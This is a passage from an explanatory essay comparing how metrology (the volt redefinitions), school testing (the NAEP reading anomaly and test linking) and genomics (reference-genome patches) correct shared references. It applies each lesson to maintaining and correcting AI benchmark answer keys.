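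The 2004 edition of the standard leaves each company to define "significant". California's former voluntary registry used 10% of base-year emissions, and the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has used 5%. Errors are counted cumulatively, so two 3% errors in the same direction would exceed a 5% threshold. Adding them together avoids the weakness in the ONS policy, under which small errors can build up over several months without a notice.

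A company should choose any materiality threshold in advance. Otherwise, it could set 5% when a correction would help it and 10% when a correction would hurt it.

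## How metrology, school testing and genomics replace a shared reference

A company can recalculate its own base year without asking anyone, but a laboratory that changes its volt standard affects everyone who compares instruments across laboratories. Electrical laboratories, school testers and geneticists have all had to correct a reference that thousands of other people relied on, and they found different ways to keep the old results usable.

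### How laboratories agreed on a volt

Many national laboratories base the volt on the Josephson effect. When microwaves of frequency f reach a junction between two superconductors, the voltage across the junction rises in steps:

voltage = n × f / K_J

Here n is a whole number and K_J, the Josephson constant, is the same everywhere. Laboratories can measure frequency very accurately, so anyone who knows K_J has an excellent voltage standard. The quantum Hall effect similarly relates electrical resistance to the von Klitzing constant, R_K.

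In the 1980s, laboratories that used the same K_J generally produced volts that agreed to within 0.1 parts per million (ppm), but nobody knew the true K_J that accurately. An international committee recommended a value in 1972 but had concluded by 1983 that the value was significantly wrong. Taylor (1987), in *Special Report on Electrical Standards*, put the error at about 8 ppm. Some countries used their own values, and the American and Soviet volts differed by almost 6 ppm.

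In September 1986 the committee asked all the laboratories to keep their existing values until 1 January 1990 and then change together. It gave researchers until June 1988 to submit new measurements, and warned that K_J would probably rise by about 8 ppm. At a conference in the summer of 1986, speakers had said the change would be worthwhile only if all the industrialised countries made it. They also wanted at least a year's notice and good evidence that no further change would follow soon. Users got more than three years' notice of the date and about 15 months' notice of the exact new value.

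The committee that oversees international measurement standards (CIPM, 1988) set the Josephson constant, K_J, at exactly 483,597.9 gigahertz per volt, for use "from 1 January 1990, and not before". It estimated that a volt based on this number might be off by 0.4 ppm (one standard error). It also set the von Klitzing constant, R_K, at exactly 25,812.807 ohms. Laboratories treated both numbers as exact when they calibrated instruments, although physicists knew the true values might differ slightly.

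### Who had to adjust in 1990

The change made the American volt 9.264 ppm larger and the ohm 1.69 ppm larger. Belecki, Dziuba and colleagues (1989), in *Guidelines for Implementing the New Representations of the Volt and Ohm*, expected it to affect thousands of instruments. They advised owners who needed accuracy finer than five times the change to adjust their instruments as soon as practical, and said those who could tolerate an error of more than ten times the change could ignore it. Owners in between had to use their judgement. For voltage, the two limits were 50 and 100 ppm, so an ordinary voltmeter accurate to a tenth of a percent (1,000 ppm) needed no adjustment.

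Owners of reference cells converted old values to the new volt by multiplying them by 0.999990736. The new volt was larger, so the same voltage equalled slightly fewer volts. The owner of a cell labelled 1.01812091 volts could change the label to 1.01811148 volts without measuring the cell again.

Belecki and colleagues told laboratories not to convert their records from before 1990. Someone might miss a file, convert one twice or use the wrong sign, and the original data could then be impossible to recover. For a chart that spanned that date, they suggested adding a second scale or plotting a converted copy. Such specific guidance was warranted because many people had mishandled the 8.4 ppm change in the American volt in 1969, which came without a detailed guide.

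### The smaller change in 2019

While laboratories used the fixed numbers, physicists kept measuring the true constants. Fletcher, Rietveld and colleagues wrote in *Electrical Units in the New SI* that the mismatch between the two had probably never caused a problem in practical calibration. In November the CGPM, the conference of governments with the final say over units, voted to end the 1990 values (CGPM, 2018). It gave exact values to the two constants of nature that determine K_J and R_K, so K_J and R_K should not need correcting again.

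| | 1 January 1990, United States | 20 May 2019, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for an unchanged voltage | Fell by 9.264 ppm | Rose by 0.1067 ppm |
| Reading for an unchanged resistance | Fell by 1.69 ppm | Rose by 0.0178 ppm |
| Notice of the date | More than three years | Six months from the vote, after years of planning |
| Who had to act | Owners of equipment accurate to about 50 ppm for voltage or 10 ppm for resistance | National laboratories and owners of the very best reference standards |

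The frozen value had been a good estimate, because the 2019 change in the volt was only about a quarter of the 0.4 ppm uncertainty that CIPM had stated in 1988.

CCEM (2017), the international committee for electrical measurement, again based its advice on each owner's needs. If an instrument's 95% uncertainty was at least 2.5 times the change, the owner could wait for the next routine calibration. At that limit, a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would contain it 87% of the time. Owners of more precise standards had to correct their values or recalibrate them before using them again. In *The revision of SI units* (2019), NPL, Britain's national laboratory, told customers that it expected them to do nothing, and it left earlier certificates unchanged.

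### Would this work for a benchmark?

The general method is to freeze a reference value by agreement, keep measuring the true value separately, change the reference once on an announced date, and publish the conversion between the old and new values. This requires a body that everyone recognises as responsible for the reference. A treaty gives the metrology committees that role, and Epoch AI has it for FrontierMath. MultiWOZ had no such body and split into separate versions. Humanity's Last Exam has two corrected versions, one from its makers and one from an outside team.

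Publishing a conversion is harder for a benchmark than for the volt. The 1990 change multiplied every voltage by the same number, but when a benchmark's maintainer corrects the answer key, no single factor converts every model's old score to the new one, so the maintainer has to regrade the models' stored answers.

Long notice is also riskier for an AI benchmark than for the volt, because developers can train models on the answer key. Three years' notice of a correction would give them three years to exploit the errors. A few weeks seems enough for published scores.

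The size of the error matters too. An error of 8 ppm affected only people with very precise equipment, so they could reasonably wait seven years for a coordinated change. Faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems affected everyone who used its scores.

Benchmark maintainers could easily adopt the rule about who has to act. METR's March 2026 correction moved its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 0.27 doublings, while the 95% interval extended about two doublings on either side. Because 2.5 times the shift is only about 0.7 doublings, well under two, a reader who wanted a rough idea of that model's abilities could have waited for METR's next estimate. Someone comparing two models would still have needed corrected figures for both.

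### The reading scores that fell too far

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to track achievement over time. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that when staff compared the 1986 reading results with earlier ones, scores seemed to have dropped substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds and risen slightly among 13-year-olds. The 17-year-olds appeared to have lost about two years of progress in two years. NAEP's director called it "a real mystery" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*).

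NAEP's 1986 test reused questions from 1984, but in booklets that combined reading with mathematics, science and computing instead of writing. An expert panel blamed the declines in scores on the test's design and administration, but the reading researcher Jeanne Chall dissented, believing they were real (Education Week, 1988). Her dissent was useful because testers who attribute every surprising decline to the test will never detect a real one.

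To find out, NAEP gave students both the 1984 and the 1986 versions in 1988. These invented scores show how such an experiment separates the effect of the booklets from a change in the students:

| Year | 1984 booklets | 1986 booklets |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 290 | – |
| 1986 | – | 279 |
| 1988 | 290 | 282 |

If the 1988 booklets were assigned to students at random, the two groups should be about equally good readers, so the 8-point gap between them must come mostly from the booklets. Adding 8 points to the 1986 score gives 287, so the real fall since 1984 was about 3 points instead of 11.

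Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading ability had fallen slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The much larger apparent falls probably came from asking the old questions in a different context. So Chall was partly right. The small gain among 13-year-olds was also false, which NAEP would have missed if it had checked only the ages with alarming results.

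According to Rothman (1990), *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the study didn't explain everything, and officials again withheld the 1986 results. The report advised NAEP to use a new question for long-range trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Its main lesson became a maxim among testers: "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

### A frozen test beside a changing one

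NAEP could not follow that maxim with a single test, because schools also wanted the test to reflect what they currently taught, so after 1986 it ran two. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* explains that the long-term test kept the same booklets and procedures each time, which allowed NAEP to report trends going back to about 1970. The main test could change with the curriculum, and NAEP used it to report trends only over short periods, between years with comparable procedures.

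NAEP ran its frozen long-term test as a parallel series to its main test, and the two sometimes gave different results. In science in 1996, the median boy in the oldest group scored higher than the median girl on both. Kolen divided each gap by half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which gave 0.35 on the long-term test and 0.22 on the main one. Kolen suggests that the difference may be partly because the long-term test relied more on multiple-choice questions. NAEP also had to pay for two programmes, and the frozen test gradually became less aligned with what teachers thought students should learn.

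Even a frozen question can change in difficulty. NAEP asked the same question about acid rain in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988, and it became easier over time. Students had probably heard about acid rain in the news, so more correct answers didn't mean they were better at science.

### Linking two tests through shared questions

When testers replace only part of a test, they can use the remaining questions to put old and new results on one scale. They usually assume that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on ability minus difficulty, as in the formula for finding faulty benchmark questions. Each test's scale has an arbitrary zero, so the same question can have a different difficulty on each. Testers can use that difference to work out how far apart the two zeros are.

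Suppose two science tests share three questions:

| Shared question | Difficulty on old test | Difficulty on new test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cells | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acid rain | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Based on the first two questions, testers would add 0.5 to every ability score on the new test to put it on the old scale. Averaging all three would add 0.9, which would credit the new students with 0.4 of progress they hadn't made. Testers therefore look for questions whose difficulty has shifted by a different amount from the rest and leave them out of the link. A real link needs many more than three questions, because with so few it would be hard to tell which one had shifted.

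Epoch AI could make such a link for FrontierMath because it left 172 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged. If it kept each model's results by problem, it could compare GPT-5.4 Pro with Claude Fable 5 on those 172 without running GPT-5.4 Pro again, and estimate how much of the 37-point gap between their published scores was real progress.

The comparison would still be unfair if Epoch AI had changed how it ran the test in the meantime, for example by letting models write more before answering. This is like changing the booklets, and the keeper can measure the effect as NAEP did, by testing under both sets of conditions. It can even test the same model twice, because the model won't remember the first attempt as a student would. But the keeper can only do this with models it can still run.

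News coverage made the acid rain question easier, and training data can do the same to a benchmark question. If a question shared between versions has leaked, newer models can score higher on it without being more capable. Benchmark maintainers should therefore link versions through secret questions where they can, and check whether newer models show unusually large gains on any of them.

Keeping a frozen series beside an evolving one is less promising for AI than for school testing, because models improve much faster than students. Claude Fable 5 already solves most of FrontierMath's corrected problems, so a series frozen at that difficulty could record little further progress. One design Kolen recommends would suit AI better. Whenever the test's keeper changed it, they would run the old and new versions side by side, then retire the old one. These overlaps could connect scores across many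 years, although each would add some error.

### Correcting the human genome without renumbering it

Laboratories use the human reference genome, a sequence of about three billion DNA letters, as a shared map. They describe a patient's mutation by its chromosome and its position, counted in letters from one end. The Genome Reference Consortium maintains the map and released version GRCh38 in 2013.

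A correction to the sequence can change these positions. If the consortium adds 1,000 missing letters near the start of a chromosome, every later position rises by 1,000. A mutation in the gene BRAF that helps doctors choose a treatment for melanoma is at position 140,453,136 on chromosome 7 in the previous version, GRCh37, and at 140,753,336 in GRCh38. A laboratory that looked up the old number in GRCh38 would check a place 300,200 letters away from the mutation and might wrongly tell a patient that it was absent.

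To avoid this, the consortium corrects GRCh38 with fix patches, which are separate pieces of corrected sequence, each with a record of where it belongs. The chromosomes keep their old sequence and numbering until the next major version, which is meant to include the patches. By 2022 the consortium had published 14 rounds of patches.

Moving to new coordinates takes a lot of work because databases of mutations, lists of gene positions and medical software all use the old ones. A program can convert most positions, but some regions have been rearranged and have no clear equivalent. At other positions the new version has a different letter, so what used to count as a mutation now counts as normal. Clinical laboratories also have to validate their tests again, and many were still using GRCh37 years after its replacement came out.

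Staying with GRCh38 also has drawbacks. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome, which added nearly 200 million letters of DNA. Researchers who use only GRCh38 can't properly study the added regions. GRCh38 also contains a false extra copy of CBS, a gene in which mutations can cause a serious metabolic disease. Software can't determine which copy a patient's DNA fragment matches, so it may miss a mutation. Laboratories can fix this by hiding the false copy, but many use the standard chromosomes without the patches, so the error remains.

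The Genome Reference Consortium nevertheless postponed the next version, GRCh39, indefinitely while it considered other designs. The complete sequence came mainly from one cell line, and no single genome represents everyone well. Other researchers are building a "pangenome" that combines the sequences of many people, and published a first draft based on 47 people in 2023. If laboratories moved to the complete sequence and then to a pangenome, they would have to convert twice. That is a good reason to wait, and the volt's users made a similar argument in 1986. But the electrical committee set a date for its change. Laboratories can't plan around an indefinite delay, and more data accumulates under the old numbering.

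Benchmark keepers have less reason than genome curators to leave corrections in separate patches, because changing the answer to question 12 doesn't move question 13. They can correct the main answer key immediately. The corrected key should be the default download, since many users will otherwise miss the corrections, as they did with the genome patches.

Stable numbering is the part worth copying. A keeper can give every question a permanent number and never reuse it, even if the question is removed. With each correction, the keeper can publish the question's number, the date, and the old and new answers. As long as no question was reworded, anyone with a model's stored answers can then calculate its score under any version of the key. For a secret test, the keeper would have to do the calculation itself and publish only the numbers of the affected questions.

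Audits that compared the answers of up to 114 models show that such records already exist for many public benchmarks. They are as useful to a benchmark's maintainer as stored DNA data is to a genetics laboratory, which can reanalyse it against a new reference genome without seeing the patient again.
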